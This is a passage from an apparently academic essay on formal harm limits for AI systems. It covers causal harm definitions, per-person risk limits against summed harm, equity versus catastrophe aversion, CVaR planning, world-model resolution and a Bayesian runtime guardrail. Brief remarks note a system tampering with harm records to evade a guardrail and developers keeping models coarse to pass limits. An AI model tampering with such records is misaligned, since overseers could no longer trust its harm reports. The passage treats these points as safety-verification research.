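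Richens, Beard and Thompson, whose rival definition Beckers and colleagues criticise, use doing nothing as the default. For example, a disease might kill half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, and another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 20% of patients die. Compared with no treatment, the first harms nobody, and the second harms the 10% of patients whom it kills but who would have recovered without it. Beckers and colleagues also compare the treatments with each other, and get 16% for the first and 20% for the second. Their main complaint is that under the rival definition, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody.

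The example specification in the current Safeguarded AI thesis uses a baseline of this kind. Switching the system off always satisfies a safety limit with this baseline, which is convenient, but the limit does not count people the system could have saved. Both definitions also require a world model that represents what would have happened to the same person under another action, and data may not reveal this. Computing causal harm is also intractable in the worst case.

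### When summing expected harm misleads

The obvious next step is to add up everyone's expected harm. Beckers and colleagues accept that this works better than adding up welfare. In their version of a familiar case, healthy Billy walks past a hospital where five patients will die unless each gets a different organ. Counting survivors favours killing Billy. But if the default for each person is their current state of health, killing Billy is the only option that harms anyone.

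This result depends entirely on the choice of default. If the default were survival for everyone, refusing to operate would harm five people, because the definition allows omissions to be causes. Operating would harm only Billy, so killing him would produce less total harm.

Summing also conflicts with a set of judgements that the philosopher Alastair Norcross described. Most people think one premature death is worse than any number of moderate headaches, including five million. They also seem to think five million headaches are worse than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, since people with headaches readily drive to a pharmacy at about that risk. Yet they think a poisonous gas that exposes five million people to the same risk is worse than one death. These judgements form a cycle, which summing avoids by ranking five expected deaths as worse than one death,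 and enough headaches as worse than either.

Beckers and colleagues instead break the cycle using a formula that replaces the probability of each circumstance with a weight $w$, which can be lower or higher than the true probability. People treat the familiar risk of driving as zero and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of gas, so the two cases differ in perceived harm even though the probabilities are equal.

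This explains the judgements better than it justifies them. Five million such drives cause five deaths on average, and a specification that weights their risk at zero doesn't count those deaths. Beckers and colleagues say that policymakers must weigh how people judge risks against how people should judge them, though the researchers suspect that people are lenient about driving partly because they value being able to drive. The formula's result also depends on how finely the world model divides circumstances. If $w$ treats one-in-a-million probabilities as zero, a modeller can remove any harm from the calculation by splitting its causes into a million equally likely cases.

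Heidari and colleagues, whose proposal Beckers and colleagues discuss, instead weight each person's probability of harm $p_i$ and score a policy by $\sum_i w(p_i)$. They assume that people exaggerate small probabilities, so $w(0.001)$ is more than 0.001. Policy A, which exposes 1,000 people to independent risks of 0.001, then scores $1{,}000 \cdot w(0.001)$, which is more than 1. Policy B, which is certain to injure one known person, scores $w(1) = 1$, so it looks less harmful than A. The score would favour A only if the weights shrank small probabilities.

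### A penalty for singling people out

Beckers and colleagues propose a collective model to deal with harm that falls on a few people. The modeller lists in advance the groups that a policy must not harm disproportionately. The score is the sum of everyone's expected harm, plus a fixed penalty $\kappa$ if any listed group's average harm exceeds the population's average by a margin $\beta$.

They suggest that the list could include every small set of people, say all sets of up to five. In a population of 1,000, there are about 8.3 trillion such sets, but a verifier needs to check only the 1,000 individuals. Write $H_i$ for person $i$'s expected harm. For any group $G$,

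$$\max_{i \in G} H_i \;\ge\; \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} H_i,$$

because the worst-off member of a group is at least as badly off as its average. If a group exceeds the margin, so does its worst-off member, who is on the list as a set of one. This holds for groups of any size, so once the list includes every individual, all the other entries are redundant.

The test is now a per-person risk limit measured from the population's average. Policy B incurs the penalty because its victim's expected harm is 0.999 above average. Policies A and C avoid the penalty, as does a policy that exposes everyone to a 50% risk of injury, so only the sum counts against that last policy.

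Because the penalty is fixed, policies are ranked by total harm alone when all of them incur it. This can happen just because the population is large. Suppose that in Billy's case everyone's default is survival, the population is six and the margin is 0.5. Operating puts Billy $5/6$ above the average harm, while refusing puts each patient only $1/6$ above it. Only operating incurs the penalty, so a penalty above 4 makes refusing the better option. If the population also includes 994 bystanders, the gaps become 0.999 and 0.995. Both options then incur the penalty, and killing Billy again ranks higher because it causes less total harm.

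### Adding harms or comparing individual claims

The best-known argument for summing is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If each person and society rank risky options by expected utility, and society prefers whatever everyone prefers, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. In *Utilitarianism and expected utility*, Broome (1987) examines how far this supports the claim that the general good is the sum of individuals' good. The utilities in the theorem represent preferences among risks, and treating them as amounts of good requires a further argument.

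A more practical argument is that a per-person limit can force a choice that injures more people. Suppose one policy gives a single known person a 0.003 risk of injury and everyone else no risk, while another gives each of 1,000 people a 0.002 risk. A limit of 0.002 per person rules out the first policy and allows the second, although the second injures about 670 times as many people on average. Anyone who didn't know which of the 1,000 people they would be would choose the first.

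The strongest reply is that people often do know who they are, and the person at higher risk may get nothing in return. Contractualists build their moral theory on this point. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon holds that right action follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and that only individuals' objections count, taken one at a time. He imagines a technician, Jones, who is getting painful electric shocks from fallen equipment and can't be rescued without interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon concludes that we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his.

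Johann Frick extended this to risk in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) by comparing people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. In his example, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 0.999 chance of full recovery and a 0.001 chance of death. The second may be the better prospect for every child, in which case no child has a complaint against choosing it, although about 1,000 will die. A per-person risk limit rests on the same reasoning.

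The most serious objection is that this view can neglect large numbers of deaths. Suppose a rescue would give a trapped miner a 0.98 chance of surviving, and the same money would raise the survival chances of 100 other miners from 0.98 to 0.9898 each. Both options save 0.98 lives on average, and many people would rescue the trapped miner, who has by far the most to lose. But comparing claims one at a time would favour the rescue even if the money could instead raise the chances of 10,000 other miners by the same amount, and about 98 more of them would die as a result of that choice. Frick answers that contractualism covers only part of morality and that the number of lives matters too.

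A specification can make the same compromise by limiting both individual risk and the expected total. With limits of 0.002 per person and 1 for the expected total, it rejects both policies in the earlier comparison, one because the risk to a single person is too high and the other because the total is.

### A lottery that always injures someone

Policy D always injures exactly one person, as policy B does, but it chooses the victim by a fair lottery, so everyone faces the same small risk. It therefore meets every probabilistic limit in the opening example, and only the cap of zero injury rules it out.

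Whether D is better than B depends on whether we judge risks before or after the outcome is known. In Harsanyi's framework, if injuring Ann is exactly as bad as injuring Ben, then tossing a coin to decide which of them is injured is just as bad as injuring either one for certain. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it gives both of them a chance of escaping injury. This preference violates the sure-thing principle, under which replacing one outcome of a gamble with an equally good one never changes how good the gamble is.

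Sarin (1982), in *Measuring Equity in Public Risk*, shows that expected utility fails to capture the value of giving people equal chances. If choosing Ann to die and choosing Ben to die each have utility $u$, tossing a coin to choose between them also has expected utility $u$, but a utility function that rewards equal chances gives the toss a higher value. Sarin therefore scores the fairness of chances once for the whole gamble, instead of averaging it over outcomes.

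Defenders of expected utility often reply that outcomes need fuller descriptions. They count losing a fair draw as a different outcome from being the patient whom a scheduler always drops, so society can prefer the lottery without violating the principle. A world model would then have to record how the system chose the person harmed, which the total $T$ does not include.

People who judge by prospects point out that D exposes everyone to the same small risk as A, and that each person might accept this risk in exchange for the system's benefits. Their opponents answer that an injury harms the victim just as much when nobody knew in advance who it would be. But it is hard to reject D for that reason and still accept A, since ten runs of A have about a 99.995% chance of injuring someone.

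To check policy D against a per-person risk limit, a verifier has to know when the limit applies. Everyone's risk is 0.001 before the draw, but one person's risk is 1 between the draw and the injury. A limit checked only at the start therefore permits policy D, while one checked again after the draw forbids the system from carrying it out.

Judging outcomes after the fact can also favour shared disasters. Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2008), in *Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity*, imagine four passengers and a lifeboat built for two. If they draw lots for the seats, exactly two die. If all four get in, either all die or all live, with equal probability. Each passenger has a one-half chance of dying either way, so a per-person risk limit can't distinguish the options. Someone who wants to avoid catastrophes would draw lots, while someone who cares about equal outcomes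 would put everyone in the boat.

*Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) defends a criterion that replaces each outcome with the level of wellbeing that would be just as good if everyone had it, then averages those levels over outcomes. Suppose wellbeing is 1 for an uninjured person and 0 for an injured one, and the criterion gives priority to the worse off by adding up the square roots of people's wellbeing. Policy C, which injures all 1,000 people or nobody, scores 0.999. Policy A scores 0.998002, and policies B and D both score 0.998001. Policy C ranks first, even though it can injure the whole town, because it never leaves anyone worse off than their neighbours.

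Gajdos and colleagues also describe two sea rescues in which each passenger has the same risk of death and each possible death toll has the same probability. The rescues differ only in who might die alone and who would die with others. The limits in the opening example can't distinguish between them, even in combination, so someone who thinks the difference matters would need a limit on which people suffer harm together.

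### Keeney's theorem on equal risks and catastrophes

Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that two reasonable aims conflict: sharing risk equitably and avoiding gambles on the number of deaths. His equity condition applies when two people face different independent risks of death. It counts moving some risk from the more exposed person to the less exposed as an improvement, as long as their order is not reversed. Any utility function over the number of deaths that satisfies this condition must be risk-prone, meaning that it ranks a gamble on the number of deaths above the certainty of the gamble's average.

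To see why, let the two risks be $p_1$ and $p_2$, with a fixed sum $s$, and let $v(k)$ be the utility of $k$ deaths. Both people die with probability $q = p_1 p_2$, so expected utility is

$$(1 - s + q)\,v(0) + (s - 2q)\,v(1) + q\,v(2).$$

Making the risks more equal raises their product $q$. This is an improvement only if $v(0) + v(2) > 2v(1)$, that is, only if an even chance of zero or two deaths is better than one certain death. If $k$ other people are certain to die, the same argument gives $v(k) + v(k+2) > 2v(k+1)$.

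The second aim is catastrophe aversion. Keeney defines it as preferring a larger chance of fewer deaths to a smaller chance of more deaths, when the expected number of deaths is the same and the only other outcome in each case is no deaths (as explained in Adler, Hammitt and Treich 2012, *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*). By this definition, one certain death is better than an even chance of two, which is the opposite of what equity requires.

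Broome (1982), in *Equity in Risk Bearing*, rejected the conclusion about risk-proneness, arguing that utility functions of this kind are incompatible with valuing fairness. For example, any function of the total gives policies B and D the same score, although D is fairer. Someone can prefer A to B because B singles out a victim, without wanting to gamble on the number of injuries. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, later counted the fairness of the process separately from the fairness of the eventual deaths.

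People's choices don't settle which aim should take priority. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982) compared the certain death of one unidentified person among $N$ people with an independent risk of $1/N$ for each person, which is the choice between D and A. Most respondents showed catastrophe aversion, which favours D. But *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich's review of studies of various social risks, found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it.

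Standard ways of adding up welfare do not produce both a preference for equal risks and an aversion to catastrophes. Adler and colleagues show that a plain sum of expected utilities produces neither. Giving extra weight to people with worse prospects produces the preference for equal risks but not the aversion to catastrophes, because the score still adds up a separate term for each person, and no term depends on how many others die at the same time.

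Keeney's conflict also depends on the risks being independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, prove that if risks are independent before and after, making them more equal always makes the number of deaths more variable. They also show that dependence can remove the conflict. In one example, two people have independent risks of $4/8$ and $2/8$, so both die with probability $1/8$. Equalising the risks at $3/8$ raises that probability to $3/8$ if the two always die together, or reduces it to zero if one person's death rules out the other's.

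A pair of limits can therefore be easy for one kind of system to meet and impossible for another. Suppose the limits are a risk of 0.002 per person and a CVaR of 3 at $\alpha = 0.01$. Of the four policies, only D meets both, because policy A's CVaR is 4.4. No policy with one expected injury and independent risks can meet both. Exposing 500 people to a risk of 0.002 each gives the least spread-out total that the per-person limit allows, and even then four or more injuries occur with probability 0.019, so CVaR is at least 4. A hospital scheduler could meet both limits by coordinating its decisions so that when one patient is injured, the others are not, but a medicine with a rare side effect could meet them only by causing fewer injuries.

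## Mathematical results on what the world model must represent

Keeney's conflict depends on whether people's risks are independent, which a world model may or may not represent. Extra variables make the check take more computation, so modellers want to leave out as many as they can. Which variables they can leave out differs a lot between the limits.

### The variables each limit needs

| Limit | Dependence between people's harms | Who is harmed | Harm earlier in the run |
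|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total harm | no | no | no |
| Chance constraint or CVaR on $T$ | yes | no | yes, the total |
| Per-person risk limit | no | yes | only for a probability of harm |
| Per-person cap | no | yes | yes, for each person |
| Probability that anyone's harm exceeds $c$ | yes | yes | yes, for everyone together |

An expected-harm limit requires the least detail from the world model. $\mathbb{E}[T]$ is the sum of everyone's average harm, whether or not the harms are independent, so the model only has to get that sum right. It can treat policies A, B, C and D as identical.

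Whether a policy meets a limit on the distribution of $T$ depends on the joint distribution of harms to different people. Policies A, C and D all expose each person to a risk of 0.001, but the probability of five or more injuries is about 0.004 under A, 0.001 under C and zero under D. A verifier that knows only the individual risks can prove no upper bound below 0.2 on this probability. A policy could reach 0.2 by injuring five people, chosen at random, in a fifth of all runs, which gives each person a risk of $0.2 \times 5/1{,}000 = 0.001$.

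The model doesn't have to record who gets hurt. A population of 1,000 has $2^{1000}$ possible sets of victims but only 1,001 possible victim counts. The model may still have to distinguish between kinds of people, such as frail and healthy patients, if the mix affects how many injuries occur.

Conversely, a per-person risk limit requires the model to record who is harmed, but not how one person's harm relates to another's, because the limit applies to each person separately. Policies B and D both injure exactly one person every time, so they can be distinguished only by a model that records who is injured. A per-person cap has the same requirements, except that the model needs to describe only which outcomes are possible, not their probabilities.

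To limit the probability that anyone's harm exceeds some level, the world model must represent each person's harm and how the harms to different people depend on each other. Suppose a radiation dose of 5 units is dangerous and a machine releases 10 units. The total is 10 whether one person absorbs all of it or ten people absorb 1 unit each, but only the first case is dangerous, so the model has to record who was exposed. Dependence matters too. If each of 1,000 people has a 0.001 probability of a dangerous dose, the probability that somebody gets one is 0.001 if they always get it together, about 0.63 if the exposures are independent, and 1 if exactly one person always gets it. A limit on the probability of any harm at all is an exception. Somebody is harmed exactly when the total harm $T$ is above zero, so that limit is an ordinary chance constraint on $T$ and the model doesn't need to record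 who is harmed.

### The accumulated-harm variable

For a system that acts over many steps, a verifier can compute expected harm by working backwards from the end. The expected harm from any state is the expected harm of the next step plus the expected harm from the state that follows. Harm that has already occurred adds the same amount to every option, so it never changes which option is better.

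Under a chance constraint, the better action can depend on how many people the run has already injured, even if nothing else about the situation differs. Suppose the specification limits the probability of five or more injuries, and the last decision in a run is between an action that certainly injures one person and an action that injures four people with probability 0.1. If the run has already injured four people, the first action makes a fifth injury certain, while the second has only a 0.1 chance of causing one. If the run has injured only one person, the first action brings the total to two, while the second has a 0.1 chance of bringing it to five.

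CVaR has the same problem. Muni and colleagues study static CVaR, which is the CVaR of the total over a whole run, and explain that it has no recursion on the original state. Applying CVaR at every step gives a recursion but measures something else. For example, suppose each of ten steps independently injures one person with probability 0.01. At $\alpha = 0.01$, every step has a CVaR of 1, so the step-by-step figure is 10, which assumes the worst 1% of outcomes occurs at every step. The CVaR of the ten-step total is about 1.44.

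Bäuerle and Ott solved the problem in 2011 by adding a variable that tracks a run's accumulated cost. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) calls this variable a stock and explains that it lets the planner search only over policies that depend on the enlarged state, instead of policies that depend on the whole history. The method starts from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which finds CVaR by minimising over a number $z$. For a fixed $z$, the planner has to minimise only the expected overshoot, $\max(T-z, 0)$, where $T$ is the total harm. To do this, it tracks a budget $b$ that starts at $z$ and falls by the amount of harm at each step. The penalty at the end is the amount by which $b$ is below zero. This penalty is an expected cost on the enlarged state, so the planner can work backwards again. A separate search then finds the best $z$.

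A learning system gets no feedback from this cost until the run is over. Muni and colleagues spread it out by charging each step for the overshoot it adds. In terms of harm, and leaving out discounting, a step that does harm $h$ when the budget is $b$ costs

$$\max(h-b,\,0) - \max(-b,\,0).$$

With a starting budget of 4 and harms of 3, 2, 0 and 1, the charges are 0, 1, 0 and 1. They add up to 2, the amount by which the total harm of 6 exceeds the budget. The new recursion also converges to the right answer with discounting. The older one then has only one bounded solution, the function that is zero everywhere, so a program that starts from an ordinary bounded guess converges to that instead. Because the budget is continuous, Muni and colleagues round it to a grid and prove error bounds that tighten as the grid gets finer.

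Plausible recursions for CVaR can be wrong. For example, Chow and colleagues built a planning algorithm on a step-by-step decomposition of CVaR, but according to Muni and colleagues, later papers showed that this decomposition does not find the best policy.

The extra variable can be small. For a limit on $P(T \ge 5)$, it needs six values, 0 to 4 and "five or more". A verifier that simulates whole runs of a fixed policy can instead add up the harm outside the model. Per-person caps need a record for each person, but the verifier can check people one by one. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes the same technique in Sauté RL, which puts the remaining safety budget into the state to handle cost limits that must hold with probability one.

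A per-person risk limit requires a record of who has already been hurt only if the limit applies to the probability of being hurt at all. Someone who faces a 0.001 risk of injury in each of two independent steps has an expected 0.002 injuries, but their probability of being injured is slightly lower because a second injury doesn't count again.

### Models that match only the averages

A world model can contain every relevant variable and still be accurate about the wrong things. Developers often train world models to be accurate only about what affects decisions. If a model gives the correct expected return for every policy, then the best policy in the model is also the best in reality, provided policies are judged by expected return.

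Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, show that this does not hold for other measures. Their example has one state and two actions. Always choosing the safe action gives a return of zero, and always choosing the risky one gives a return spread evenly between $-2$ and 2, so both have an expected return of zero. A model in which both actions always return zero gets every expected value right, so it is perfect by the usual test. But it does not distinguish between the actions, even though the worst 1% of the risky action's returns average $-1.98$.

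They prove that such models are always good enough only for measures that are increasing functions of the expected value. They also show that the loss from relying on such a model can be large, and that it grows as a measure puts less weight on good outcomes. Similarly, a model trained on averages may not distinguish policies A and C, which have the same expected total but very different CVaRs.

Kastner and colleagues prove that a model can support correct planning for any risk measure if it gives the right distribution of returns for every policy. Such a model is intractable to learn in general, because describing a distribution can require infinitely many numbers. They therefore propose matching a chosen set of statistics, which allows correct planning for some risk measures but not others. The specification's writers then have to choose the type of limit before anyone trains the model.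 Changing from an expected-harm limit to a CVaR limit later may require a new model, even if the old one passed all its tests.

### Resolution and cell averages

Few models will represent every person separately. A model of a city or a health service is more likely to sort people into cells, for example by age and district, and store an average risk for each. This makes a policy like B easy to miss.

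If all 1,000 people share one cell, policy B has an average risk of 0.001 and passes a ceiling of 0.002, although one person is certain to be injured. If the victim's cell has $m$ members, its average risk is $1/m$, which exceeds 0.002 only when $m$ is less than 500.

A verifier can get a sound bound without finer data. No one's harm is negative, so one person's expected harm can't exceed the total for the cell:

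$$\mathbb{E}[h_i] \le \min(h_{\max},\; m \times \text{cell average}),$$

where $h_{\max}$ is the greatest harm a person can suffer. This always rejects policy B at a ceiling of 0.002, but it usually rejects policy A as well.

| People per cell | Average in the victim's cell, policy B | Sound bound on individual risk, policy A |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
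| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.001 |

Policy A passes only when cells have at most two members, which is almost the same as modelling everyone individually. The model needs less detail if the modeller can justify assuming that nobody's risk is more than twice the cell average. The multiplier is then 2 whatever the size of the cell, and policy A passes even with all 1,000 people in one cell. But the guarantee then depends on that assumption, which policy B violates.

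Merging people can also distort the distribution of the total. If a modeller spreads policy B's one expected injury evenly over the cell and assumes independence, policy B becomes identical to policy A in the model, and its CVaR is calculated as 4.4 instead of 1. This error overstates the tail risk. Assuming independence for policy C understates it, because the calculated CVaR is again 4.4 when the correct figure is 100.

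### What one person's risk means

Making cells smaller raises the question of where to stop. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, asks what it means to say that a man called Sam has a certain risk of dying in the next 12 months. An insurer might look up what fraction of people of Sam's age, sex and smoking habits die within a year. Adding his diet and exercise would give a different number. Each further detail shrinks the group of matching people until only Sam is left, and there is little evidence that the frequency settles to a stable value along the way.

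Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, notes that valid medical prediction methods can give the same patient very different risks because they use different risk factors. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* cites Alan Hájek's argument that the problem affects every interpretation of probability.

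Dawid's most constructive proposal starts from individual forecasts and tests them against groups. The forecasters may use only specified information, such as each person's age and medical history, and their forecasts should match the actual frequencies in every subgroup that this information can define. Dawid cites a theorem that any two sets of forecasts that pass this test must converge as the number of people grows. The information therefore very nearly determines the risks, but because the theorem holds only in the limit, it can't determine the risk for any single person. No method can guarantee forecasts that pass the test.

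A person's risk can have different valid values depending on the information used, and the values obtained by adding information average out to the original one. For example, among people whose risk is 0.4 based on a few facts, forecasts that add more facts will vary from person to person but will still average 0.4.

Whether a policy meets a per-person risk limit can depend on which variables the world model includes. Suppose a medicine injures exactly the people who carry a certain gene variant, and each person independently has a 0.001 chance of carrying it. In a world model without genes, everyone's risk is 0.001 and the medicine looks like policy A. In a model that includes each person's genes, carriers have a risk of 1 and the medicine exceeds the limit, even though it injures the same people. A person's risk in the coarser model is the average of their possible risks in the finer one,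 so the highest of those is at least as high as the coarser risk. Adding a variable to the model can therefore make a per-person limit harder to meet but never easier. In a model detailed enough to predict every injury, each risk is 0 or 1, so a ceiling of 0.002 allows no injuries.

A developer could therefore make the limit easier to meet by keeping the model coarse. Dawid thinks people who have more detailed information should use it, but he also sees a reason for restraint, because detailed forecasts are harder to check against outcomes. He suggests that a statute could list the characteristics that count in court, where risk scores influence parole. A safety specification could include a similar list.

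The philosopher Burri (2022) goes further and argues that principles of permissible risk should not refer to quantified individual risks, because the estimates an agent can use will probably not fit the agent's own situation. This is a good objection to calling 0.002 somebody's true risk, but a weaker one to a limit with explicitly specified variables. Such a limit is a definite claim about everyone who shares the same description, though it protects people less individually than its wording suggests.

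### Following one person in a large population

When people affect one another, a model with a separate state for each of them quickly becomes too large to check. *Fluid Model Checking* (Bortolussi and Hillston, 2012) shrinks the model by representing one individual exactly and everyone else only as an average.

The method applies to a population of $N$ agents, each of which moves at random among a few states. As $N$ grows, the fraction of agents in each state approaches a smooth path that differential equations describe. Any single agent still moves at random, but its chances of changing state depend on the rest of the population only through those fractions. Solving the equations and then analysing one agent gives, for example, the probability that it reaches a bad state within an hour.

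Bortolussi and Hillston tested this on computers that send requests to servers and may time out while waiting. With two clients per server, the results agreed well with 10,000 simulated runs, even for a population of 15. The calculation was about 100 times faster than simulation for 15 agents and 1,000 times faster for 150, and its running time does not grow with the population. Their *Efficient Checking of Individual Rewards Properties in Markov Population Models* (2015) extends the method to quantities that one agent accumulates over time, using a bike-sharing scheme as the example. A limit on each person's expected harm requires this kind of calculation, with harm as the quantity.

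The central theorem establishes that the error vanishes as $N$ goes to infinity, but it gives no figure for the error in an actual population of, say, 1,000 people. Bortolussi and Hillston acknowledge that known error bounds are "very loose" and depend on the length of the run. *Model Checking Markov Population Models by Stochastic Approximations* (Bortolussi, Lanciani and Nenzi, 2017) adds corrections for finite populations, which make the approximation more accurate but not exact.

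*Mean Field and Refined Mean Field Approximations for Heterogeneous Systems* (2021) proves the stronger result that the error in each individual's state probabilities shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. This holds even if every individual behaves differently, so it is more relevant to people. To use the result as a bound, a verifier also needs the constant of proportionality. If the approximation gives a risk of 0.001 and the ceiling is 0.002, the error must be at most 0.001, so with 1,000 people the constant must be at most 1.

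Explicit bounds for finite populations exist in special cases. Simon (2015), in *Bounds for the expected value of one-step processes*, uses two simple equations to bound the expected value of one class of processes from above and below. *Differential Equation Approximations for Population Games using Elementary Probability* (2023) describes an error bound by Benaïm and Weibull for models in which agents revise their strategies in a game. Without such a bound, even a yes-or-no answer about whether a probability meets a threshold can be unreliable when the probability is near the threshold. *On-the-fly Fast Mean-Field Model-Checking* (2013) shows that the limiting model and a sufficiently large population give the same answer, provided the probability in the limiting model doesn't equal the threshold. The result doesn't establish how large the population must be.

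Fluid model checking is also unsuited to limits on total harm. In the large-population limit, the agents in any fixed group behave independently of one another, and the population as a whole has no randomness. The method assumes that each event directly involves a fixed number of agents, however large the population, so it cannot represent a single fault that floods a whole town. It can check individual risk under policy A but not under policy C, which violates its assumptions.

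### Counterfactual harm and identical predictions

Even a complete set of correct probabilities isn't enough for some specifications, which count harm only if the person would have avoided it under another action.

*Same Predictions, Different Harms* (Qi and Xiong, 2026) examines models that simulate patients under different treatments. In its main example, a patient receives treatment A or B and then enters one of three health states, each with probability 1/3. All patients get the same care after that, and in every state half of them have a bad outcome. Qi and Xiong ask how many patients would have a bad outcome under A but a good one under B.

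A treatment can change which state patients enter without changing any patient's outcome. This happens if half of all patients do badly in every state and the other half do well in every state.

The share of patients harmed can also be a third. Suppose each patient would enter a different state under B than under A, and would do badly in one or two of the three states. If the six possible patterns of response are equally common and unrelated to which states the patient enters, half of the patients in each state still do badly. But for any pair of states, two of the six patterns have a bad outcome in the state entered under A and a good one in the state entered under B, so A harms a third of patients compared with B and helps another third. Both versions give the same probability for every combination of treatment, state and outcome, so no randomised trial that records those three things could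 distinguish them.

From the two treatments' overall risks alone, the fraction harmed could be as high as one half. That would require every patient's outcomes to differ between the two states they might enter. A yes-or-no outcome can't differ between all three pairs of states at once, though, which brings the maximum down to a third. Qi and Xiong show how easily this improvement disappears. Let $\delta$ bound how often the treatment changes a patient's response within the same state, and let $\rho$ bound how far responses depend on which states the patient would enter. The possible fraction harmed then runs from 0 to

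$$\min\left\{\tfrac12,\; \tfrac13 + \tfrac{\rho+\delta}{2}\right\},$$

which is back at one half once $\rho + \delta$ reaches a third. Ordinary patient data generally do not reveal either number. When Qi and Xiong applied their analysis to two public simulators, one of them for sepsis, it gave no tighter bounds than a simpler comparison of states two at a time.

A common way to compare treatments in a simulator is to run it twice with the same random seed and treat the two runs as the same patient. This produces a definite number of harmed patients, but the number depends on how the code turns random draws into outcomes, and programmers may not have intended that choice as a claim about medicine.

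A specification can avoid the problem by comparing probabilities instead of individual outcomes. Both treatments in the example have a risk of one half, so switching adds no risk on average. The guardrail that compares the odds of harm with and without the system's answer needs only these two probabilities, but it can't detect a treatment that harms a third of patients while helping another third.

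### Uncertainty about the model itself

Modellers rarely know that a model is right, and their uncertainty can make injuries to different people statistically dependent. Suppose a new medicine has a 0.1 probability of being dangerous, in which case it injures each of 1,000 people independently with probability 0.01. Otherwise it is harmless. Each person's overall risk is 0.001 and the expected number of injuries is 1, as under policy A. But the probability of five or more injuries is about 0.097, because everyone's risk depends on whether the medicine is dangerous, which is unknown. A modeller who gives each person an independent risk of 0.001 will calculate that probability as about 0.004.

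The more cautious approach requires the limit to hold in every plausible model. The highest individual risk in either model is 0.01, so the medicine fails a ceiling of 0.002 that it would have met on average. This protects people even if nobody can agree on the 0.1, but the result then depends on which models count as plausible.

Bengio and colleagues derive a way to choose them from data. Their method runs while the system is operating, and bounds the probability of one yes-or-no harm event, $H = 1$, for each action that the system proposes. It starts with a list of theories and a prior probability for each, and updates these probabilities as observations come in. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable, and keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction $\theta$ of the combined probability of itself and all those above it. (Bengio and colleagues write $\alpha$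 for this fraction.) Call the set of theories that remain $I_\theta$. If the true theory $\tau^*$ has prior probability $P(\tau^*)$ and $\theta < \delta\,P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$P(H = 1 \mid x, \tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in I_\theta} P(H = 1 \mid x, \tau)$$

at every time and for every proposed action and situation $x$.

The proof works because observations rarely lower the true theory's probability by much. If $w$ is the current probability of the true theory, then $1/w$ never rises on average as observations come in. The chance that it ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is therefore at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true theory's probability never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. This bound is more than $\theta$, so the true theory stays in the set, and the most pessimistic theory in the set predicts at least as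 much harm as the true one.

As long as the set contains the true theory, the highest value that any theory in it predicts for a quantity is an upper bound on the value under the true theory. The same reasoning would cover CVaR or expected harm, although Bengio and colleagues state it only for yes-or-no events. It also allows a separate bound for each of 1,000 people without increasing $\delta$, because none of the bounds can fail unless the true theory drops out of the set.

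A simpler theorem covers independent observations from a fixed source. After enough data, a single theory suffices for the bound, the one with the highest product of its own probability and its predicted probability of harm. But the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, so a verifier can't tell whether the bound already holds.

The guarantee can be very conservative. Bengio and colleagues tested it in a simulated game with ten actions, in which a reward above a certain level counted as an explosion and ended the game. There were 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards, so a 95% guarantee requires $\theta$ to be below about 0.00005. With $\theta$ close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented explosions but left the agent with little reward. With $\theta$ close to 1, it rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed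 about as well as averaging over the theories, but the theorem gives no guarantee once $\theta$ exceeds $1/1{,}024$.

Limiting the risk of each action doesn't impose the same limit on the whole run. Bengio and colleagues calculate that if every action had a 0.1 probability of causing an explosion, a game of 25 actions would end in one with probability 0.93. To limit harm over a run, the guardrail would also need to track how much risk the system has already taken.

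Another difficulty is that data about harm come from records. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when someone records it. Their predictions are identical as long as the records are accurate, so observations can't favour the right one. Bengio and colleagues propose making $\theta$ small enough to keep both theories. The guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper with the records, if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

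All of this assumes that the true theory is on the list. If every theory on the list gives the patient in bed 12 the same risk as everyone else on the ward, the guardrail can miss a scheduler that always drops that patient, because no theory assigns the patient a high enough risk.

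## Complexity results and proofs about a known model

When the verifier knows which theory on the list is true, checking a limit against that world model can still range from a routine calculation to a problem that no known method solves. The difficulty depends largely on how harm builds up in the model, and on whether the verifier has to check a given policy or find one that satisfies the limit.

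### Expected harm as a linear program

The usual model for these calculations is a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, a set of actions in each state, and, for each action, the probabilities of the possible next states. Probabilistic model checking means computing the probability of an event, or the average of some quantity, in this model. Piribauer and Baier (2024) explain in *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* that the choices in the model can also represent things without known probabilities, such as what users type. The verifier then computes the worst result over all possible choices.

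Expected harm is easy to handle because it is linear in how often a policy uses each action. Suppose every run eventually ends, and let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that a run takes action $a$ in state $s$. For every state $s$ before the end of the run, these numbers satisfy

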